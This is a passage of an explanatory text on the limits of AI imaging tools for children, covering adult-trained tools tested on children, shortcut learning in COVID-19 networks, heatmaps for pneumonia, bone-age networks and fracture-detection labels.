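Doctors use ultrasound and MRI more in children because neither involves ionizing radiation. Ultrasound is difficult for AI developers because the images move and what they show depends on the person holding the probe, as Shelmerdine, Ciet and colleagues (2023) explain in *The unintended consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) in paediatric radiology*, a paper from the artificial intelligence task force of the European Society of Paediatric Radiology.

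This also limits how a radiologist can check a flag. Urbanside's chest radiologists checked a circled spot by scrolling through the neighbouring CT slices. If software flags a saved ultrasound frame of a child's bowel, there may be no neighbouring frames, and a heatmap cannot show what the operator left out of view. In that case, someone has to scan the child again.

MRI provides neighbouring slices, but young children move and blur them, and a repeat scan may require sedation. CT is quicker but exposes the child to radiation. Shelmerdine and colleagues describe a network that learned to find fractures on radiographs from labels based on CT or MRI. If it flags a fracture that nobody can see on an adult's radiograph, a radiologist might order a CT scan to settle the matter. That decision is harder with a child because of the radiation.

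### Few specialists to catch an error

Many children's scans are read by radiologists who mostly read adults' scans, or by doctors who are not radiologists. Such readers may mistake a large thymus for a mass, just as a network trained on adults' scans does, so a flag that matches their reading is almost no extra evidence for it. A paediatric radiologist would probably recognize the thymus and ignore the flag.

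Shelmerdine and colleagues expect wrong AI results to sway inexperienced readers more than experienced ones, as happened in Dratsch's mammography experiment. They note that staff shortages are worse in paediatric radiology, and worry that hospitals might use an AI tool to avoid paying for paediatric expertise.

A wrong result can also be reassuring. Muringathuparambil and colleagues gave Google's MedGemma model a radiograph of an infant boy with a large collection of fluid around the heart. The heart's outline was plainly enlarged and round, but the model's output described a normal heart size and clear lungs. Their review is mainly about low- and middle-income countries, where a general clinician may have nobody to ask.

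### Adult tools tested on children

In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies that applied adult tools to children without adapting them, all but two of which reported worse results than in adults. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) tested the Lunit tool on 2,273 radiographs in South Korea. The table combines some of the figures from these two papers with those from Freiburg. The Dice score measures how well two outlines match, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

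| Task and measure | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining the lungs on radiographs, Dice | 0.95 | Under 2: 0.37; 2 to 10: 0.83; 11 to 17: 0.94 |
| Outlining organs on CT, Dice | 0.80 to 0.92 | Up to 2: 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Lunit, eight chest findings, accuracy | 97 to 99% (manufacturer's figure) | All ages: 87.5%; over 2, ignoring enlarged hearts: 96.9% |
| Lunit, any relevant chest finding, AUROC | Not tested in Freiburg | 2 to 6: 0.91; 7 to 14: 0.96 |
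| Pneumonia on radiographs, AUROC | 0.95 | 1 to 5: 0.82 |
| Lung nodules on CT, neural network, sensitivity | 95.5% | 4 to 17: 53.1% |
| Lung nodules on CT, older software, sensitivity | 83.9% | 4 to 17: 68.4% |
| Thyroid nodules on ultrasound, AUROC | 0.92 to 0.94 | Average age 15.5: 0.91 to 0.93 |

Results were consistently worst in the youngest children. In the South Korean test, about 230 of roughly 285 errors (81.5 per cent) were in children aged 2 or under. In Freiburg, the tool found about as much disease in younger children as in older ones, but its specificity was 74 per cent at ages 2 to 6 and 90 per cent at ages 7 to 14. A flag therefore deserved less weight in a preschool child than in an older one, although the tool displayed it the same way for both.

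Factors other than age could also explain these gaps. Most networks do worse at a new hospital, whatever the patients' ages, so the fairest comparison would be with adults at the same hospital. The children's lung nodules were also smaller, averaging 5.4 mm compared with 11.0 mm in adults. The older software, which used features hand-designed by engineers, did worse than the neural network in adults but better in children. This is one result from 59 children, but it shows that the better tool for adults is not necessarily better for children.

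### What the labels say about age

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), the latest count of paediatric labels, found that 42 of the 952 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 (4.4 per cent) had labels that specifically included patients under 18. In radiology the figure was 18 of 723, or 2.5 per cent. Only five distinct products were exclusively for children, and the first reached the market in 2020. The list has grown considerably since November 2024, so today's share may be different.

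Most labels are unclear about use in children. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that 565 gave no age and another 102 referred to all ages or to adults and children in general. None of those 102 listed a registered clinical trial that would show whether children had taken part.

Even a device whose label includes children may not have been tested in them. Laborie and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 149 devices labelled for paediatric use. Manufacturers had included children in the validation data for 28 and used only adults for 22. No information was available for the other 99. The study's total is much higher than 42, probably because it also counted devices with general labels.

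### Telling children from adults

A public collection from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China contains 5,856 chest radiographs of children aged one to five, 4,273 showing pneumonia and 1,583 normal. Early in the pandemic, some developers of COVID-19 networks used this collection for their images of patients without the disease. Their COVID-19 images came mostly from adults. Michael Roberts and colleagues pointed out in a 2021 review that a network trained on such a mixture could score well by telling children from adults.

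Suppose that every COVID-19 patient in a dataset is an adult, and that a network simply flags every adult. Its results depend entirely on who is in the comparison group:

| Patients without COVID-19 | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All young children | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Half young children, half adults | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |
| All adults | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

The first row looks like a perfect test for COVID-19, while the last shows what would happen on an adult ward. A real network would probably also use some signs of disease, so its results would fall between those of the shortcut and those of a test based only on signs of disease.

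As with the hospital marker, a test on held-back images would not reveal the problem. A test on COVID-19 patients from another hospital could also miss it if the researchers again took their comparison images from Guangzhou. They would need to compare adults with adults to detect it, much as Zech and colleagues compared patients within a single hospital.

Heatmaps might not have revealed the problem either. They sometimes showed that DeGrave's networks relied on letters at the edge of the film. But a child's chest differs from an adult's in the size of the heart, the shape of the ribs and the outline of the lungs, so a network could recognize a child from the same areas where a radiologist looks for disease.

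Every child in the training data was negative for COVID-19, so the shortcut would lower an infected child's score because the image looked like a child's. The review that exposed the problem covered more than 2,000 publications and, as Shelmerdine and colleagues recount, found no model fit for clinical use.

### Heatmaps for childhood pneumonia

The Guangzhou collection is also the usual source of images for networks that detect pneumonia in children. Many papers on these networks add Grad-CAM or LIME to make them "explainable", and two recent ones draw similar conclusions about their heatmaps from rather different evidence.

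*Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (Khadidos, Nanyonga and colleagues, 2026) compared EfficientNet-B0 with a network that had CheXNet's 121-layer design. EfficientNet-B0 performed better. It flagged 388 of 390 children with pneumonia, but also 94 of 234 healthy children. If 10 per cent of the children at a clinic had pneumonia, these rates would give about 100 correct flags and 360 false ones per 1,000 children. The network's AUROC was 0.965, so a higher threshold would probably have removed many of the false flags.

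Khadidos and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM and LIME "confirmed" that the networks used clinically relevant parts of the lungs, but they report no ratings by radiologists and no measurements of overlap with marked disease. They count the maps in the networks' favour both when the heat matched visible opacities on correctly flagged films and when it was spread over healthy areas on normal films. They do not analyse the maps for the 94 healthy children whom the network flagged, the maps a doctor would most need to understand.

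Ridwan (2025) is more careful in *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection*, acknowledging that nobody compared the paper's heatmaps with regions marked by experts and planning to do this with paediatric radiologists. To try to measure when a heatmap is unreliable, the software runs the network 20 times on the same film, switching off random parts of the network each time, and records how much the heatmap varies.

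The map was highly uncertain in important regions for 83 per cent of false flags and 12 per cent of correct ones. There were 36 false flags and 384 correct ones, so about 39 per cent of flags with uncertain maps were wrong, compared with about 2 per cent of the rest. That would be a far better warning than Chapagai's group obtained from ordinary heatmaps. But Ridwan does not say how the important regions were chosen or whether variation in the score alone would have worked as well. Some of the films had also been used to decide when to stop training.

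Ridwan also found that in one upper corner zone, the average heat was about twice as high on normal films as on pneumonia films (0.544 and 0.275). The difference could be harmless, or the network could be using a marker or some other shortcut. Covering that zone and running the network again would help show which.

Both papers rely on one hospital's films of children aged one to five, so their results don't cover newborns or teenagers. Neither paper tested its network on children from another hospital, which seems to be a common weakness. The review *Explainable AI* cites a finding that 44 per cent of AI models in paediatric surgery were interpretable, but only 6 per cent were both interpretable and externally validated.

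### Recommendations and the evidence for them

The European task force recommends either building tools for children or fully testing adult tools on children before use. It also wants paediatric radiologists involved from the start, varied test data and continued monitoring after installation. *AI implementation in pediatric radiology for patient safety* (Shelmerdine, Naidoo and Kelly, 2025) sets out a joint position with radiology societies from several continents, arguing that existing guidance mostly concerns adults. The 2026 reviews are more specific about age.

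**Age as an input.** Muringathuparambil and colleagues suggest giving the network the child's age or training separate networks for different ages. They cite no experiment that compares a network with and without this information. How developers add age would matter. The simplest way is to add one more term to the final weighted sum:

$$z=b+\sum_k w_k a_k+v\cdot\text{age}.$$

This raises or lowers every score at a given age by the same amount, so it only does the work of an age-specific threshold. If $a_k$ is 1 for a wide central shadow and 0 otherwise, the shadow adds $w_k$ to the score of a baby and a twelve-year-old alike. To treat the shadow as normal in one and suspicious in the other, its weight has to change with age:

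$$z=b+\sum_k (w_k+u_k\cdot\text{age})\,a_k.$$

With $w_k=0$ and $u_k=0.3$, the shadow adds 0.3 at age 1 and 3.6 at age 12. With such a network, a radiologist could also enter a different age and see whether the flag disappears, which is a simple counterfactual explanation. But age could also become a shortcut, as happened with the COVID-19 networks.

Several studies have already reported results by age band, and the differences they found are the best argument for doing so. A review led by Amit Gupta also calls for this practice, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* (2026). A single accuracy figure of 87.5 per cent would have misled doctors treating infants and doctors treating teenagers, in opposite directions.

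Training networks on children's images has worked well for outlining organs. Retraining raised the Dice scores for organs on CT to between 0.78 and 0.97 across all age groups, and training on a mixture of adults' and children's scans worked as well as training on children's scans alone. The evidence that it helps detect disease is weaker. Laborie and colleagues cite an adult-trained pneumonia network with an AUROC of 0.74 on the Guangzhou films, compared with 0.91 to 0.99 for networks trained on children. The child-trained networks had probably learned from the same hospital's films, which would exaggerate their advantage.

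**Local testing and thresholds.** The Lunit tool normally flags a finding at a score of 15. Two groups looked for better thresholds for children and moved them in opposite directions. Agarwal and colleagues raised the threshold to 44.5 for all findings together, which removed about 76 of 134 false flags but missed 15 more of the 200 children with disease. They chose the threshold and measured its effect on the same children, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Laborie and colleagues describe a later study in which Shin's group lowered the threshold to 11 for pneumothorax, 14 for consolidation and 6 for fluid around the lung. Sensitivity for pneumothorax in children aged 2 or under rose only from 50 to 60 per cent.

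The two results may not conflict, because the Freiburg threshold also covered enlarged hearts and widened mediastinums, which produced many false flags, while the Korean thresholds applied to single findings in the lungs and the space around them. Still, a hospital could not just copy either group's thresholds.

Most hospitals see too few sick children to collect enough cases on their own. At Freiburg's rate, a hospital would need about 24,000 films to collect 50 cases of pneumothorax, before dividing them by age. Both 2026 reviews that discuss registries recommend that hospitals share their test results. Together, 25 hospitals that each had as many films as Freiburg could collect 50 cases.

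## Bone age and fractures in children

Images of children are scarce, but less so for two routine examinations, hand radiographs taken to assess skeletal maturity and radiographs taken after an injury. The RSNA published 14,036 hand radiographs with bone ages for a competition in 2017, and researchers have since trained many networks on them. In Graz, Sorantin and colleagues trained a fracture network on 258,866 radiographs of children. A radiologist can check a suspected fracture by looking at the bone, but a bone age is harder to check because it summarizes the whole hand.

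### The atlas and the bone-by-bone method

Doctors use bone age to investigate early or late puberty and unusual height, and to predict a child's adult height. They usually judge it from the left hand and wrist, where the bones appear, change shape and fuse in a fairly predictable order.

Most radiologists estimate bone age by comparing the radiograph with the Greulich-Pyle atlas, which has 31 standard images for boys and 27 for girls. According to *Evaluation of Bone Age in Children*, the atlas images come from about 1,000 white children of well-off families in Cleveland, Ohio, whom Greulich and Pyle studied between 1931 and 1942. The reader starts with the standard closest to the child's actual age, compares the radiograph with the neighbouring standards, and then goes through the bones in a set order. The standards are close together in infancy but about a year apart for much of later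 childhood.

The Tanner-Whitehouse method scores 13 bones separately, including the two forearm bones and selected bones of the thumb and fingers. The reader compares each bone with pictures of successive stages, adds up the points, and converts the total into an age. In an example from *Bone age assessment* (Tewattanarat, Chaisiwamongkol and colleagues, 2026), a girl's hand matched the atlas standard for 11 years but scored 10 years 9 months bone by bone. *Discordance among skeletal maturity indicators* cautions that such results, although expressed in the same unit, are based on different bones, rules and reference children.

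Tewattanarat and colleagues had 12 specialists read 1,725 radiographs using both an atlas method and a bone-by-bone method, with three specialists reading each radiograph. For one girl, the atlas readings were 8 years 10 months, 10 years and 11 years, while the bone-by-bone readings were 9 years 8 months, 10 years and 10 years. Across all the radiographs, though, readers differed by about 6.6 months on average with either method. Each reader used both methods in the same session, so one estimate may have influenced the other.

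When radiologists and endocrinologists (hormone specialists) used the atlas, their readings differed by up to about 16 months in either direction, even after leaving out the most extreme 5 per cent of differences. The study calls the agreement between readers excellent because the correlation was 0.98, but a high correlation is easy to get when the children range from infants to 19-year-olds.

### How a network arrives at a number of months

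*Probing an AI regression model for hand bone age determination* (Wang, 2021) describes a network for boys' hands. The software blacks out everything outside the hand and shrinks the image to 299 by 299 pixels. Layers of filters and a final averaging step reduce the image to 2,048 numbers, much as CheXNet reduces a chest radiograph to 1,024. Further layers of weighted sums combine these into one number, which is the estimated bone age, so the software does not convert it to a value between 0 and 1. Girls mature earlier than boys, so developers either train a separate network for each sex or enter the child's sex along with the image.

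The precision of the result comes partly from the training. Suppose that two thirds of readers would match a certain kind of hand to the 11-year standard and one third to the 12-year standard. Training that penalizes squared errors pushes the output toward the average label:

$$\tfrac23\times 11+\tfrac13\times 12=11.33\ \text{years}.$$

The tool would report 11 years 4 months, although no reader chose that age and the atlas has no image for it. The extra four months reflect how the readers were divided. This may be why the paediatric radiologist at Urbanside could not explain a result such as 11 years 8 months.

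It also makes the result hard to check. If children's true bone ages are spread evenly between yearly standards, a perfect reader who picks the nearest standard will be off by up to six months, and by three months on average. A perfect network would therefore differ from a perfect reader by three months on average.

Some tools seem to give only ages that appear in the atlas, so their estimates tend either to match the radiologist's exactly or to differ by months. In *Beyond chronological age* (Schön, Meißner and colleagues, 2026), the commercial tool BoneAge gave exactly the same age as the radiologists' reports for 45.1 per cent of 1,516 children in Dresden. Only another 15 per cent of its estimates were within six months of the reports, and the average difference was 6.4 months.

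### What "correct" means when readers differ

No laboratory test gives a child's true bone age. Martin, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, define it as the average rating that very many experts would give using the atlas. They evaluate BoneXpert, a commercial tool that more than 200 hospitals had installed. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

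The RSNA competition had 200 test images, each with six readings. The readings of one image had a standard deviation of 0.68 years, so the average of six has a typical error of about 0.68/√6, or 0.28 years. BoneXpert's typical difference from that average was 0.45 years. If the two errors are independent, the tool's own error was

$$\sqrt{0.45^2-0.28^2}\approx 0.35\ \text{years}.$$

Martin and colleagues arrive at 0.33, having used a slightly larger figure for the readers' error.

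These figures suggest how far a radiologist should move toward the tool. Suppose the radiologist estimates 9 years and the tool 10. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives

$$\frac{9/0.68^2+10/0.35^2}{1/0.68^2+1/0.35^2}\approx 9.8\ \text{years}.$$

The radiologist should move about four fifths of the way from their own estimate to the tool's, even if the tool gives no explanation. The radiologists at Urbanside generally kept their own estimates, which probably made their reports worse if their tool was this accurate. The calculation assumes that the radiologist's and the tool's errors are unrelated, and that the tool handles this radiograph as well as it handled the test images.

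BoneXpert also did better when it and the reader disagreed widely. Among 8,250 radiographs from Tübingen, Martin and colleagues found 121 on which the tool and the original reader differed by at least 1.8 years. Three readers then rated these again without knowing the earlier results. The original reading was more than 1.5 years from the new average in 72 cases, and the tool's in 6. Those radiographs were part of the tool's training data, however, and comparing the tool with the reader could not reveal errors they shared. Averaging many readers' ratings also does not remove a mistake they all make, such as one caused by the choice of children in the atlas.

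### The randomized trial

David Eng of Stanford University led a trial in which 93 radiologists at six US centres assessed bone age with or without a network's estimate. A panel of four experts supplied the reference. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, gives the results:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 739 | 792 |
| Average difference from the panel | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
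| Difference above 12 months | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Difference above 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

The average error fell by only about 18 days. David Rubin, who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought this unlikely to matter to patients. The drop in large errors seems more useful. For every 1,000 children, 37 fewer estimates differed from the panel's by more than a year.

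At one centre, radiologists were less accurate with AI than without it. They started out more accurate than radiologists at the other centres, and they more often changed an accurate AI estimate for the worse. Their higher starting accuracy could explain a smaller benefit from AI, but not a decline. The trial compared readings with and without an AI estimate, so it does not show whether an explanation would have helped these radiologists decide when to overrule the estimate.

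Two children in the group without AI show how hard that decision can be. The panel put the bone age of a 76-month-old girl at 41 months. The network estimated 46, but the radiologist reported 69, perhaps drawn toward her actual age. For a 140-month-old boy, the panel's figure was 100.5 months, the radiologist's 105 and the network's 126. The radiologist and the network differed by about two years in both cases, and a radiologist could not have told from the network's estimates alone that the first was nearly right and the second badly wrong.

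Rubin also suggested that developers stop using radiologists' readings as the standard. A network trained on large databases to forecast something clinically useful might do more than predict a radiologist's reading, and doctors could eventually compare its forecasts with what happened.

### Altered images and unfamiliar children

Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, summarize tests of the network that won the 2017 competition. In external validation, the network was about as accurate on 1,202 radiographs from an outside collection as on 1,425 from the competition. The group then rotated and flipped the images, changed their brightness, contrast and resolution, and swapped black and white. According to *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, 15 of 21 alterations significantly changed the network's average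 error.

AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports that turning the hand upside down lowered the average estimate from 135.2 months (just over 11 years) to 97.8 months (about 8 years). The average error rose from 6.9 to 45.2 months. More children also ended up in the wrong category of normal, delayed or advanced development.

A radiologist would notice an upside-down image of a hand and rotate it, but might not notice a moderate change in brightness. When a representative of the developer asked how often such images occur in practice, Samantha Santomartino conceded that some of the alterations were extreme, but said that rotated and oversaturated images were not uncommon. Milder alterations also led to errors.

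A tool can reduce this risk by rejecting unsuitable images. BoneXpert rejects an image if it is too blurred, if processing has made it too sharp, or if fewer than eight bones pass its checks. In the RSNA collection, it rejected 59 images (0.4 per cent) for having too few acceptable bones and another 80 for being too sharp. When an image is rejected, the radiologist knows not to rely on the tool for that child, whereas an ordinary heatmap gives no such warning. Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024), in *Iterations on a Classic*, instead set out to train a network that could cope with widely varying images.

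Testing a bone-age network on different children at a different hospital can affect its accuracy as much as altering the images. In *digiBONE*, Chakladar, Oza and colleagues (2026) applied a network trained on the RSNA images to radiographs of children in Pune, India. Its average error rose from 7.2 to 12.4 months in boys and from 8.4 to 9.4 months in girls. Retraining only the last layer, on about 1,000 local radiographs for each sex, reduced the error to 5.7 months in boys and 5.9 months in girls. The children, the X-ray equipment and the doctors who supplied the labels had all changed, so the cause of the initial rise in error is unclear.

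In Dresden, agreement between the tool and the radiologists varied with the reason for the examination. They differed by an average of 4.1 months in orthopaedic patients, 6.6 in children with genetic or hormonal disorders and 6.7 in children with cancer. Age could explain much of this, because the orthopaedic patients were three to five years older on average, and the gap narrowed with age. The results were more worrying for the 37 children with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormonal disorder that can speed up bone growth. The tool matched the radiologist exactly in only 27 per cent of them, and its average estimate was seven months lower. However, the tool was compared with a single radiologist's report for each child, and the radiologists knew the diagnosis and the child's actual age.

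Many studies exclude the hands that are hardest to assess. *Retrospective Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Effectiveness of a New ... Algorithm* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared a bone-by-bone network with three paediatric radiologists on 560 Korean children, but excluded any with congenital anomalies or bone destruction.

### Maps of the hand

*Artificial Intelligence Class Activation Mapping of Bone Age* averages activation maps across groups of 30 children of similar age. The areas that most influence the network's estimate shift between the wrist, thumb and knuckles as children get older, and the maps highlight the wrist bones at a younger age in girls, who mature sooner. This fits what radiologists know about growth.

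Averaging makes the general pattern clearer by removing patches that appear on only one or two maps, but a radiologist with one doubtful result needs to know about those patches.

Wang raised the brightness of one pixel at a time by a single unit and recorded how the estimated age changed. The wrist mattered most in young boys and less in older ones, and the shafts of the bones in the palm mattered least. Yet within the hand, the estimate was most sensitive to the muscle between the thumb and index finger, which contains no information about bone age. Wang suggests that an unexpected object or noise there could cause an error.

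The two kinds of map can also give conflicting results. Wang cites earlier Grad-CAM-style maps with one small hot area for most children between 3 and 12, which would suggest that the network used very little of the hand. Wang's own maps, made from a different network, suggest that it used nearly all of the hand. Both could be right, since the networks were different.

Even a saliency map that accurately showed which regions influenced the network's bone age estimate would give the radiologist little to dispute. The wrist appears in every hand radiograph, and highlighting it does not show whether the network rated it as typical of age 9 or age 11.

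### Rating the bones separately

BoneXpert uses conventional image analysis rather than one large network. It outlines each bone, estimates its age, and averages the ages of 21 bones in the forearm, palm and fingers. A radiologist who thinks it has misjudged one bone can work out how much that matters. If the bone's age is two years too high, correcting it lowers the average by 2/21 of a year, or about one month, so a single mistake is rarely a good reason to reject the result.

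The tool also discards any bone whose age differs from the average by more than 2.4 years in children over 7, or by a smaller margin in younger children. This protects the result from errors, but in some children the bones really do mature at different rates. Martin and colleagues report that most users still look at the radiograph themselves, mainly for signs of underlying disease.

Chakladar and colleagues treat uneven growth as useful information. Their system, digiBONE, has one network for the bones of the palm and fingers, one for the small wrist bones (the carpals), one for the ends of the forearm bones, and one for the whole hand. To label the training images, doctors rated each region with the rest of the hand covered. The system then combines the four estimates:

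$$\text{bone age}=\alpha\,\frac{\text{short bones}+\text{carpals}+\text{forearm}}{3}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{whole hand}.$$

Two children with the same bone age may now have visibly different results if, for example, one has mature fingers and the other mature carpals. But the weight $\alpha$ is only 0.24 for boys and 0.49 for girls, so the whole-hand network, which gives no breakdown, still determines most of a boy's result. If a radiologist lowers a boy's carpal age by a year, his bone age falls by 0.24 × 12/3, or about one month. The system then rounds to the nearest atlas age, so the final result may not change.

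Combining the estimates reduced the average error from 5.7 to 4.7 months in boys and from 5.9 to 4.9 months in girls. Chakladar and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on the same images they used to measure the error, so the error would probably be higher on new images. Rounding to atlas ages may also have lowered the error, because the labels came from atlas ages too.

### Fracture labels taken from reports

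The Graz fracture network covered all parts of the body and had an AUROC of 0.889. Sorantin and colleagues describe this as an accuracy of nearly 90 per cent, but an AUROC does not measure the share of correct answers.

The labels make the figure hard to interpret. They came from radiology reports, which record whether an examination found a fracture but not which image showed it. The network used only front views, and a front view was labelled positive even if the fracture was visible only from the side.

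Suppose that the test labels had the same problem, and that a perfect network ranked every visible fracture above every normal image but could only guess when nothing was visible. If a share $x$ of the positive images showed no fracture, its AUROC would be

$$(1-x)\times 1+x\times 0.5=1-\frac{x}{2}.$$

With $x$ at 22 per cent, this gives 0.89. The real network surely makes mistakes, but its measured AUROC does not distinguish them from errors in the labels.

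Several of the same Graz researchers also helped build a collection with labels on the images themselves. Nagy, Janisch and colleagues (2022), in *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning*, published 20,327 annotated wrist radiographs from 6,091 patients. *MFSD-YOLO*, a network trained on this collection, can learn nine categories, including text on the film and features a radiologist can look for, such as fractures, metal, new bone forming along the surface, and the pronator sign (a displaced layer of fat that can indicate a hidden fracture).

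Tests of fracture networks also need a reliable standard. Pervez, Hasan and Norrish (2026), in *Convolutional neural networks in paediatric fracture detection*, pooled studies that used human readers as the standard. If those readers miss a fracture and the network finds it, the study counts the finding as a false alarm. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* used a stronger standard, CT or short-term follow-up, to establish whether the hip was broken in children under 8 at four Chinese hospitals.

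Accuracy figures can also mislead when fractures are rare in the test set. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Orthopedics* cites a network that classified 93 to 95 per cent of 5,150 radiographs correctly. Only 850 of the radiographs showed a fracture, so calling all of them normal would have been right 83 per cent of the time. The review also gives AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.844 for a study of arm fractures, but its wording is too unclear to tell how much the AI helped.

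### Looking where the box points

A box or heatmap helps more with a fracture than with a bone age. It marks a place where the edge of the bone should be broken or bent, which the radiologist can check on a second view or by asking whether the child is tender there. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, a box helped physicians most with a broken rib, which is easy to overlook.

A network trained on hand-drawn boxes produces a box as part of its answer, whereas a heatmap is computed afterwards to explain the network's score. Sorantin and colleagues show a layer-wise relevance propagation heatmap of a 15-year-old girl's broken ankle and say that redder areas represent a higher likelihood of fracture. But the method divides the network's score across the image, so the colours do not give the chance that the bone is broken.

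Growth plates make a network's output harder to check, because they can look like fractures. A fracture can also run along the growth plate and leave almost no sign if the bone has not shifted. The box the network draws shows the reader where to look, but the reader has to know what a growth plate there should look like at the child's age.

In an invented example, a tool marks fractures on 100 children's wrist X-rays, but only 60 show fractures and the other 40 show normal growth plates. A paediatric radiologist who recognizes 30 of the growth plates and dismisses no fractures accepts 70 marks, and 86 per cent of them are right. An emergency doctor who cannot tell growth plates from fractures accepts all 100, and 60 per cent are right. The box the tool draws around a suspected fracture may only make that doctor more likely to believe a false mark.

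A follow-up radiograph often shows whether a child had a fracture, because a healing fracture usually forms new bone that is visible a week or two later. A hospital that follows up its doubtful cases can therefore learn how often its tool marks normal growth plates as fractures. Bone age can't be checked this way, because a later hand radiograph shows how the child has grown since, but not which of two earlier estimates was right.
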